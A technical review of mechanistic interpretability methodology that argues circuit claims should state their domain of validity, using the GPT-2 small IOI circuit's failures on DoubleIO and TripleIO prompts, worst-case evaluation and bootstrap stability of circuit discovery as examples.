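Invariance is a good way to compare two circuit accounts that use the same variables to explain the same outcome. It cannot determine how detailed the variables should be, because more detail never counts against an account and one that gives the full weights always ranks highest. It therefore makes sense to choose the outcome, the level of detail and the permitted error before asking which account holds under more interventions. If neither account's range of interventions contains the other's, reporting both ranges is more honest than inventing an overall score.

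Guidance deserves more weight than it usually gets. A circuit claim that holds only in narrow conditions can still be useful to someone who knows those conditions. Even a claim that holds in 95% of cases is hard to rely on if nobody can tell when it will fail.

The tests in the table are applications of these philosophical measures to circuits.

| Measure | What it rewards | Test on a circuit |
|---|---|---|
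| Invariance (Hitchcock and Woodward) | Correct answers about how the outcome would change under a wide, gap-free range of interventions | Patch, scale and blend the activations of the circuit's components, and compare the predicted outputs with the actual ones |
| Specificity (Griffiths and colleagues) | Fine control of the effect by the settings of the cause | Sample settings from a stated distribution and measure how much information they give about the output |
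| Abstraction (Weslake) | Application of the whole explanation to many possible systems, without redundant parts | Change weights that the account doesn't mention and check whether it still describes the network |
| Strict invariance (Imbert) | A wide range of circumstances in which the outcome would still occur | Alter details that the account treats as irrelevant and check whether the model gives the same answer |
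| Lack of fine-tuning (Azhar and Loeb) | An outcome that doesn't depend on exact parameter values | Scale each component's output and record the range over which the answer stays the same |
| Generality, cohesion and accuracy (Strevens) | The most general causal model that still describes one kind of process and closely matches the event | Remove detail step by step, and check that the same mechanism operates in every case the account covers |
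| Five dimensions (Ylikoski and Kuorikoski) | Non-sensitivity, precision, factual accuracy, integration and cognitive salience | Vary the background, and ask people to predict the model's outputs from the account alone |
| Breadth (Blanchard and colleagues) | Holding in more background conditions | Vary the prompts and the rest of the network, and count the conditions as well as the prompts in which the claim holds |
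| Guidance (Blanchard and colleagues) | Specifying the background conditions that the claim needs | Violate each stated condition in turn, and check that the claim fails then and holds otherwise |

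## Stating a circuit claim together with its domain of validity

"These heads perform the IOI task" sounds like a finding, but it is hard to think of a result that would refute it. The sentence mentions no prompts, no measure of success and no way of interfering with the heads, so its defender can live with almost any experiment. To make it testable, a researcher has to add its domain of validity, which is the range of inputs, interventions and networks over which the claim should hold within a stated error. A scoped claim has at least six parts:

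- the behaviour, and the metric that measures it
- the distribution of inputs
- the class of interventions
- the network or networks
- the error the researcher will tolerate
- the conditions under which the researcher expects the claim to fail

Describing the behaviour is harder than it seems. For the IOI task, researchers have to decide whether the model succeeds when it ranks "Mary" above "John" but a third word above both. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend mapping edge cases and patterns of breakdown as well as measuring benchmark performance. This also helps with the last part of the list, because it suggests where a claim is likely to fail.

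### Estimands and equivalence classes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state claims about a network's internals in the language of causal inference. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. For a circuit, it might be the average change in the logit difference that mean-ablating a given set of heads causes over all prompts of a certain kind. An estimator is a procedure for approximating that quantity, such as averaging over 1,000 sampled prompts.

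A claim's intervention class is the set of manipulations it covers. Joshi and colleagues sort manipulations by whether the researcher changes the input, the raw activations, features learned from the activations, or the weights. Two claims about the same heads have different intervention classes if one covers only ablation and the other also covers patching and scaling.

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that we cannot tell apart using the available ways of interacting with the model. One illustration is a pair of iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and different values for different classes. Measuring it then tells us which class contains the correct hypothesis, but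 not which hypothesis in that class is correct.

Circuit researchers usually have evidence that fits more than one circuit. For example, a faithfulness score can't distinguish the full IOI circuit from the version without backup and negative heads, but knocking out the regular name movers can. A scoped claim therefore needs a seventh part, a list of the rival circuits that the evidence doesn't rule out. Until that list is empty, it is safer to write "a circuit" than "the circuit".

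### Pearl's three rungs

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. Let h be the model's activations at some layer (or features computed from them), and let y record whether the model refuses.

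On the rung of association, a researcher tests whether h predicts refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) ≠ p(y). A positive result supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer. It doesn't establish that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both h and the refusal.

On the rung of intervention, the researcher sets h to some value h̃, lets the rest of the network run, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). If they differ, the researcher can claim that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that h is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

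A counterfactual question concerns one particular run. For example, after a jailbreak x₀ succeeds, a researcher might ask which activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer supports a claim about that run but not about other prompts.

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: inferring the hidden factors that produced the observed run, changing the variable, and predicting the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues think that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are therefore interventional.

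This seems too strict for claims about activations. The prompt and the weights determine every activation in a network like GPT-2 small, and the researcher has both, so rerunning the prompt with one activation changed shows exactly what the model would have produced with that change. Their point is stronger for claims about concepts. To find out what a model would have done had it represented a request as harmless, we need to know which activations carry that information, and we can't learn that from a patch. One of the open questions they list is when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

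A claim can go beyond its evidence by being on a higher rung, or by giving one answer when several fit the evidence. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of about 54% could imply a higher rung than the method reached. The average for circuit-discovery papers was 64%.

These figures are uncertain. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation under human oversight, and when seven models classified the same claims under identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The figures depend heavily on how individual words are classified. The annotators' codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, while the same paper's checklist for researchers puts it on the bottom one. Researchers can avoid this dispute by reporting which activations they replaced and how much the metric changed.

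### A subgraph, an algorithm and the full model

"This circuit does IOI" could mean that the subgraph suffices for the behaviour, that the subgraph runs a named algorithm, or that the full model uses that algorithm. Each of these claims has its own domain of validity.

A subgraph is sufficient if the output stays close to the full model's when a researcher replaces every other component. The domain of this claim is a set of inputs and a method of replacing the other components. A subgraph that had memorised an answer for each template could pass this test, so passing does not show how the subgraph works.

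To show that the subgraph runs an algorithm, a researcher must also intervene on its intermediate steps. If the IOI circuit removes the repeated name, then changing the signal about which name is repeated should change the answer as the algorithm implies. A claim about an algorithm also covers a wider range of inputs. "Output the name that is left" gives a definite answer for a sentence with three names, two of them repeated, so a researcher must say if the claim is only about sentences with two names.

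Testing the claim about the full model requires making the same interventions with every other component running. A network might have two separate routes that each find the right name. Either route suffices in isolation, and either may run the algorithm, yet altering the signal in one might not change the network's answer. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87% is evidence only that their circuit suffices. Their patches of the position signal are better evidence about the model, because they left the rest of the network in place.

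Joshi and colleagues add that a sufficient component need not be necessary, and they endorse patching in both directions to test for each.

### Carrying a result over to other inputs and networks

Transportability is the formal question of when a causal result from one population holds in another. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory, and Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted it. In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in how common some feature z is, and x has the same effect in both once we know z. Then

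P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

P describes the population where the experiment took place, and P\* the one we want to know about. To apply the formula, we measure the effect separately for each value of z, then weight the results by how common each value is in the new population.

Suppose that patching a certain head lowers the logit difference by 3 on short prompts and by 1 on long ones. If 80% of the test prompts are short, the average drop is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. If only 20% of the prompts in a new population are short, we should expect an average drop of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. A researcher who reported only the first average would overstate the head's effect on the new prompts by 1.2.

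Within a single network the weights stay the same, so this calculation can fail only if the new prompts differ in some respect that z leaves out. That is still a serious limitation, and reweighting cannot estimate the effect on a kind of prompt that never appeared in the experiment. Separately trained networks have different weights, so a component's effect may differ even on identical prompts, and the formula no longer applies. Without an independent reason to expect the same effect, the claim should list only the tested networks.

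### Exceptions and ceteris paribus clauses

Almost every circuit claim has exceptions, and philosophers have long argued about how to treat generalizations with exceptions. Galileo's law of free fall, for example, is false for a stone sinking through water. The traditional repair is to add a ceteris paribus clause ("other things being equal"), so that the law applies only when nothing interferes. But if anything that makes a body deviate from the law counts as interference, the repaired law is trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* presents the danger of being either false or trivial as a major challenge for such laws.

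One proposed solution is that "All Fs are Gs" is a legitimate law of this kind if some further condition, called a completer, would guarantee G together with F, even if nobody can state that condition. Woodward objects that this counts far too many generalizations as laws. "All human beings with normal brains speak English with a southern US accent" has a completer, roughly the right upbringing, but nobody would use that generalization to explain a person's accent.

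Woodward raises a related objection in a later paper, *There Is No Such Thing As a Ceteris Paribus Law*, and *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* summarizes it. The objection is that a deterministic system always has a completer, a further condition under which the generalization holds. This applies directly to neural networks. For example, the rule that GPT-2 small answers with the first name in the sentence is nearly always right when the indirect object comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This condition is precise and easy to check, but the rule still doesn't explain the answer, because it fails when someone swaps the first two names.

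Woodward prefers to state a generalization and its domain separately. Nineteenth-century physicists explained electrical phenomena with Maxwell's equations long before anyone knew that the equations break down at quantum scales. They needed to know that their experiments fell inside the domain, but not exactly where it ended. The domain's boundary can therefore be stated roughly, whereas a vague condition inside the generalization would leave it with no definite content.

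Even a precise boundary may add little to an explanation. Physicists expect general relativity to fail below a tiny distance called the Planck length, but adding "above the Planck length" to its equations doesn't explain what happens below it. Similarly, excluding some prompts from a circuit claim helps readers judge when to rely on it, but the explanation gets deeper only when it also predicts what the model does on those prompts.

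Lange's *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* denies that a ceteris paribus clause is hopelessly indeterminate. That may be true in a mature science, where specialists largely agree on what counts as interference. Interpretability researchers still have several ways of switching off a single attention head, so they are better off stating the conditions under which a circuit claim holds.

### Honest narrowing and rescue after the fact

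Stating a domain also tempts people defending a claim to exclude the prompts on which the claim fails. After enough exclusions, the domain is just a list of the prompts on which it holds.

A researcher can legitimately exclude prompts from a circuit claim if they state the exclusion before the test and if other people can tell which prompts it covers without checking whether the claim held on them. "Prompts with more than two names" meets the second requirement, but "prompts on which the model uses a different mechanism" meets it only if the researcher also gives an independent sign of that mechanism, such as where the name mover heads attend.

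The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a similar safeguard, requiring an interfering factor to explain something besides the law's failure. Woodward replies that this doesn't separate good generalizations from bad ones, because a southern upbringing explains many things besides an accent, and a good generalization may have messy, ad hoc exceptions. Woodward is right about what makes a rule explanatory, but when we exclude a case still affects how much evidence we have for the rule.

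Suppose a claim fails on 5 prompts out of 100, and the researcher then looks through 20 unrelated yes-or-no features, each present in half of the prompts. There is roughly a 70% chance that at least one feature will be present in all five failures or absent from all five. Restricting the claim to the other half of the prompts removes every exception from the data, but gives no reason to expect the claim to do better on new prompts.

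Researchers can still learn from failures. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of a pair of genes has an even chance of entering a sperm or egg cell. The geneticist L. C. Dunn discovered that a gene variant for taillessness in house mice violates this law. Biologists were already using the law when the exception was found, but they can identify the variant for themselves and check the law on other genes. A circuit claim narrowed after a failure likewise needs testing on fresh prompts, as though it were a new claim.

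Cases where an author predicts that a circuit claim will fail are also worth testing. If the claim holds there, the author was wrong about what the circuit depends on.

### The IOI claim, line by line

Joshi and colleagues give "These heads perform the IOI task" as an example of top-rung wording. In the table, this becomes a claim that the heads suffice for the behaviour, based on Wang and colleagues' experiments.

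| Part | Scoped claim |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and metric | At the end of the prompt, the model gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject. The metric is the average logit difference. |
| Inputs | Prompts from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, with two names, one of which occurs twice |
| Interventions | Replace the output of every head outside the circuit, and of circuit heads at token positions outside it, with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. Leave the MLP blocks running. |
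| Network | GPT-2 small, with its published weights |
| Tolerated error | The average logit difference stays within 0.5 of the full model's |
| Expected failures | Knocking out all the MLP blocks after the first, or removing certain damaging sets of heads from both the circuit and the model |
| Rivals left standing | The smaller circuit without backup and negative heads |

The measured gap was 0.46, so the circuit passes the threshold of 0.5. But whoever chose that threshold already knew the result, so the circuit needs to be tested against it on fresh prompts. The metric is also an average, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out. A claim about individual prompts would need a stricter criterion, such as "within 0.5 on at least 95% of prompts".

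To claim that the full model uses the position of the repeated name, a researcher would have to rewrite several lines. The intervention would be Wang and colleagues' patch of the position signal, with the rest of the model running. The tolerated error would set the least the logit difference must fall when that position changes, and the most it may fall when only the name changes. The rival to exclude would be a rule that tracks the name itself. If the researcher also claims the whole three-step procedure, the input line matters more, because the procedure also covers sentences with three or more names. Unless that line restricts the claim to two names in advance, a failure on sentences with three names counts against the claim.

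## Testing the circuit on inputs it was not found on

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit on prompts where the subject's name occurs twice and the indirect object's name once. Their three-step procedure also has implications for other kinds of prompt, and a researcher can check these without searching for a new circuit:

1. Hold the circuit fixed, along with the method of replacing everything outside it.
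2. Write new kinds of prompt, including some where the claimed algorithm gives the right answer and some where it gives a wrong answer or none. Record these predictions before running anything.
3. Run both the circuit and the full model on each kind.

Running both the full model and the circuit is important because the account can be wrong in two ways. If the full model gets the right answer where the algorithm gives none, the model isn't using that algorithm on those prompts. If the circuit's output differs from the model's, the circuit isn't sufficient for the behaviour on those prompts, whatever algorithm it runs. The prompts where the algorithm should fail are usually more informative, since almost any account of IOI implies that GPT-2 small will still answer correctly when the prompt mentions a park instead of a store.

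### Prompts that break the IOI algorithm

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, made the algorithm fail by repeating the indirect object's name. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the drink, and their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench". Both names now occur more than once, so removing every repeated name leaves no answer. If we instead read the algorithm as suppressing the most frequent name, it wrongly answers "John" on TripleIO.

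Nainani and colleagues ran both GPT-2 small and the circuit found by Wang and colleagues on 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives their average logit differences, and the last column gives the gap between them.

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) | Gap (circuit − model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | −0.365 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | +0.604 |
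| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | +1.947 |

A score above 1 means that the circuit does the task better than GPT-2 small, so it doesn't accurately explain what the model does on these prompts. GPT-2 small's logit difference falls by about 65% from base IOI to TripleIO, while the circuit's barely changes. A prediction based on the circuit would therefore have missed almost all of the drop caused by the two extra sentences.

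The full model's results are also evidence against the algorithm. On DoubleIO, the model's logit difference is 2.118, which makes the right name about eight times as probable as the wrong one, but the algorithm gives no answer. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the model does worse on prompts like these, but they didn't run the circuit on them.

### S2 hacking

The circuit's success is an artefact of the evaluation. Nainani and colleagues call this artefact S2 hacking, where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject (here, the second "John").

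Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the duplicate token heads and induction heads only at S2, because no other name repeats in a base prompt. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit therefore also removes what these heads do at other positions. On a DoubleIO prompt, this removes the signal that "Mary" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads then receive a repetition signal only about John, so they shift the name movers' attention from John to Mary.

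The knockout removes the information that makes the prompt hard. The researcher must also label one position as S2, which requires knowing which name is the subject and therefore which answer is right.

Nainani and colleagues traced the effect head by head, dividing each head's attention to the token that favours the right answer by its attention to the token that favours the wrong one. The effect starts at head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero), a duplicate token head whose ratio is close to 1 in the full model but much higher in the circuit. The same is true of two later induction heads, 5.5 and 5.9. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still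 usually gets the answer right.

On base prompts there is no second "Mary" signal to remove, so no amount of further testing on them would have exposed the problem.

### The same heads without the algorithm

Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to look for a new circuit on each variant. Both times they found the same 26 nodes. The DoubleIO circuit keeps all 110 edges of the base circuit and adds 10, which carry information from the second "Mary". The TripleIO circuit adds 10 more for the third. The base circuit's edges make up 92% (110/120) of the DoubleIO circuit and 85% (110/130) of the TripleIO circuit.

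The new circuits have logit differences of 1.621 and 0.974, or 77% and 79% of the full model's. They match the model better than the old circuit did because they are worse at the task. The extra edges carry the information that Mary is also repeated, so the S-inhibition heads partly suppress the right answer.

Components can therefore persist even where the stated algorithm fails. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, but this is true only of the list of heads, not the three-step procedure. Their results better fit a graded rule, in which the heads suppress each repeated name to some degree and the model favours the name they suppress less. On Hitchcock and Woodward's theory, this rule is a deeper explanation because it treats repetition of the indirect object as a variable, whereas the original procedure left it as a background condition.

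The graded rule is incomplete until we know what determines the degree of suppression. Nainani and colleagues found that the model does better on DoubleIO when the indirect object is the first name in the prompt. They also found a previous token head, 2.2, that attends mostly to the first name, but they left the rest of the mechanism to future work.

### Prompt families

The order of the names also matters on ordinary IOI prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. Its method, ACC++, needs only one run of the model and no patching. For a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the outputs of earlier components into the separate directions that the head can read. It then removes the signals along these directions, starting with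 the most influential, until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the process repeats further upstream.

GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clusters, one for prompts where the indirect object comes first and one for prompts where the subject does. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the clusters followed the wording of the templates instead. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these clusters prompt families.

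Both GPT-2 families use the name mover head 9.9, but it receives very different signals in each. When the subject comes first, four heads mark the indirect object as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the name they mark. When the indirect object comes first, this cue can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A list of heads would not reveal the difference. The descriptions of these signals are only suggestive, because a language model wrote them and 37% of the signals in GPT-2 small failed a statistical test of whether their descriptions fit.

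*Query Circuits* (2025) also reports that circuits differ between prompts. Circuits for single prompts shared only 30–50% of their edges with the circuit for the whole task, although one sub-circuit appeared in the circuits for an IOI prompt and all five of its paraphrases. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no edges with those for the other.

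But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that such differences can be superficial. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task, using tokens from different frequency bands. The circuits looked specialized, but the edges specific to one band also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A better test is therefore to run a circuit found on one kind of prompt on another kind.

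Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 136 pairs of variants, covering four tasks and three models. For a circuit Cᵢ found on variant i, the loss of faithfulness on variant j is

Δ = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Dⱼ is a set of test prompts for variant j, and f is faithfulness. Rai and colleagues counted a loss as a failure only if it exceeded a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. One of the larger losses came from a task where the model must recall which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

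Searching for one circuit on a mixture of prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit that scores well on a varied test set may combine two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed the box task with arithmetic and found a single circuit that scored 0.70 on boxes and 0.92 on arithmetic. But the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Most of the mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of these two circuits.

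### Average and worst-case scores

Even within one kind of prompt, a circuit can match the model well on average and still fail badly on some inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the activations outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. This is zero when the two give every token the same probability, and it grows as the circuit gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the model.

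For the IOI circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 but was 9.25 at the 99th percentile and 14.64 at worst. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when an object is romantic. A circuit for completing a range of years diverged less, averaging 2.09 with a maximum of 5.31. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's.

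The average score is the right measure of how well a circuit accounts for typical prompts. Worst cases matter more if someone wants a guarantee or if an adversary might look for failures. But the maximum of a sample is a poor estimate of the worst case, because it tends to rise as the sample grows. A high percentile is easier to estimate. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that, with 1,282 independent samples, the 96th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples, with a margin of 0.05 percentage points.

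Wu and colleagues think that extremely bad faithfulness scores on individual prompts are mostly harmless, because they come from dividing by a small number. If the model's logit difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.5, the gap is 0.4 and the faithfulness is 5. If the values are 3.5 and 3.9, the gap is still 0.4 but the faithfulness is 1.11. This is a good reason to report the gap as well as the ratio. But small denominators don't explain the IOI circuit's poor performance on TripleIO, where the gap itself is more than five times as large as on base prompts.

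A circuit can also do well on average while failing on a particular class of prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separated the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues' circuit matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because errors are rare, the circuit still matches the model's choice on about 98.8% of all prompts.

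Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing heads. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In 107 of these, the right answer returned when they replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what the heads would have read if the object had been a snack. This supports the earlier suspicion that the object, which the three-step algorithm leaves out, matters, but it does not support the idea that romance is involved.

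### Predicting generalization from circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, starts with subtasks instead of a fixed circuit and examines whether the model relies on the same edges in each. The importance of an edge e is

c(e) = E[L(M₍ₑ₎(x), y) − L(M(x), y)]

where M₍ₑ₎ is the model with that edge ablated, and L scores its output on prompt x against the correct answer y. Sun ranks the edges by importance for every subtask and compares the rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average ρ between randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε, however we divide up the task (within a chosen set of divisions). This isn't stability in Woodward's sense, because it concerns which edges matter to the model, not whether a stated generalization continues to hold.

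Sun tested gemma-2-2b on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, with one subtask for each of the 64 pairs of lengths. Sun counted two subtasks as equivalent when ρ was at least 0.6, which produced about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, as though the model had not learned that a + b = b + a. Its accuracy on the two orders sometimes differed by more than 20%.

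More stability isn't always better, so to interpret a stability score, a researcher has to know which changes to the input ought to matter. In a Boolean expression whose only operator is "not", adding parentheses never changes the truth value, but the model phi-1.5 relied on different edges when there were parentheses, and its accuracy fell by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the value, so a good model might well use different edges.

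Sun's case studies cover only a few models and tasks. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on 13 models by comparing the units each model uses for sums in digits with those it uses for sums in words. Models with more overlap were more accurate on sums in English words (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish words (0.58), but the correlation for Italian (0.47) wasn't statistically significant. On individual problems, a model that hardly used its digit circuit almost always got the answer wrong, but heavy use didn't guarantee a correct answer. A simple measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness slightly better than overlap did in English and much better in Spanish.

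### Certificates for small input changes

However many inputs a researcher samples, others remain untested. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, remove this gap for small regions of input space. They call a circuit C input-robust over a region Z if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here f_G(z) is the full network's output, f_C(z) is the circuit's output with the rest of the network fixed at chosen values, and δ is the tolerated error. The region might contain every image that differs from a given one by at most a tiny amount per pixel. To certify a circuit, Hadad and colleagues join it to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use a verification program to prove that no input in the region breaks the bound.

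They tried this on small image classifiers for four datasets. When they chose circuits by testing sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% of them, depending on the dataset, stayed within the bound throughout the region. When they used the verifier at every step of the search, all of them stayed within it. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components instead of 16.5 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, but finding one took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling.

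Verification programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Even if they could, a certificate for a small region around a base IOI prompt would not cover DoubleIO prompts, which add whole words. Certificates can replace sampling within a small region, but researchers still need to test other kinds of prompt.

### Reporting where the circuit fails

Pooling different kinds of prompt can make a circuit look more faithful than it is on any one kind. On a test set with equal numbers of base IOI and DoubleIO prompts, the model's average logit difference would be 2.801 and the circuit's 2.921, giving a faithfulness of 1.04. That is closer to 1 than the score on either kind alone, because the circuit's shortfall on one kind cancels its excess on the other.

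Reporting which kinds of prompt fall within the tolerated error (0.5 for the scoped IOI claim) is more informative. On Nainani and colleagues' figures, the circuit passes on base prompts and fails on DoubleIO and TripleIO, so the boundary lies between one mention of the indirect object and two. When the variants form a series, such as the first to eighth object in the box task, a researcher can report the last variant that passes and the first that fails. A noise floor like Rai and colleagues' helps researchers avoid mistaking a chance dip for a boundary.

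For each kind of prompt, the report should give the number of prompts, the logit differences of the model and the circuit, and a high percentile of the error. Zhang and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, and counting a wrong answer as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same one.

### What a narrow circuit can still explain

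A defender of the IOI circuit could reply that it was only ever an account of base prompts. Failure on DoubleIO doesn't invalidate the patching results on base prompts, and Woodward doesn't require an explanatory generalization to hold everywhere. There may also be no broader circuit to find. Wu and colleagues doubt that a comprehensive circuit can be found for a task that people can phrase in endless ways. Rai and colleagues recommend defining each circuit's scope by the examples that rely on the same mechanism, rather than by the task.

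This reply is right about the subgraph, provided we can tell which prompts the circuit covers. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that assigning new examples to a mechanism is still an open problem.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the algorithm. "Remove every repeated name" and "suppress each repeated name to some degree" give the same answer on every base prompt, so testing on base prompts can't show which is correct. Testing on DoubleIO prompts can distinguish them, and because GPT-2 small uses the same heads on both kinds of prompt, the DoubleIO result is also evidence about how the model handles base prompts.

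## Repeating the discovery on resampled data and changed settings

Running the IOI circuit on DoubleIO prompts tests a fixed circuit on different inputs. A researcher can also repeat the search for the circuit, using a different sample of prompts or a different rule for keeping edges. GPT-2 small's weights stay the same, so if the search returns a different circuit, either the search is unreliable or more than one circuit is correct.

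### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem in statistics. Take one edge e, one clean prompt x and one corrupted prompt x′. The importance of the edge on this pair is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Y is the output metric, such as the logit difference, and Mₑ(x) is the activation that the edge carries on prompt x. The first term is the metric when the model runs on x but the edge carries its value from x′. The second is the metric on an ordinary run on x. If patching an edge lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.0, the edge's importance on that pair is −0.5.

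A different pair of prompts would give a different number, so S is a random variable. The quantity researchers want is its population mean,

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)]

which is the average over every pair in the distribution. They estimate it from a finite sample, then apply a selection rule, such as keeping the 100 edges with the largest averages (ignoring sign).

Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact importance of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the faster gradient-based approximation that EAP-IG refines, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

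An average can be reliable even when individual values vary this much. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean (0.5/√100), and 1,000 prompts reduce it to 1.6%. Errors this small matter mainly because of the selection rule.

Suppose the rule keeps 100 edges. Eighty score far above the cutoff, and the other 20 come from a group of 40 with nearly equal scores. If noise determines which 20 are kept, two searches will share about 80 + 10 = 90 edges, for a Jaccard index of 90/110, or 0.82. Now suppose only 20 edges score far above the cutoff, and the other 80 come from a group of 160 with nearly equal scores. The two searches will share about 20 + 40 = 60 edges, and the index will fall to 60/140, or 0.43, even if the scores are no noisier than before.

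### One hundred bootstrap datasets

A bootstrap dataset is a random sample drawn with replacement from the original dataset, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets and reran EAP-IG on each. They used three tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than, in which the model completes a range of years) and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version). They also ran EAP-IG on newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

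They measured the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits and the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. Their published averages for paraphrasing leave out the agreement task because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. This distorts the comparison, since the Llama circuits for agreement had very high errors. The last two columns of the table therefore show averages over only the five combinations of model and task that have results for all three kinds of data.

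| Data for each search | Overlap, as published | Error, as published | Overlap, same five combinations | Error, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap gives the least stable circuits, which is odd because it is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples. On IOI, the base Llama model's circuits had an average error of 0.66 with bootstrap datasets and 0.15 with newly generated ones. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the original and generated datasets may differ in some other way.

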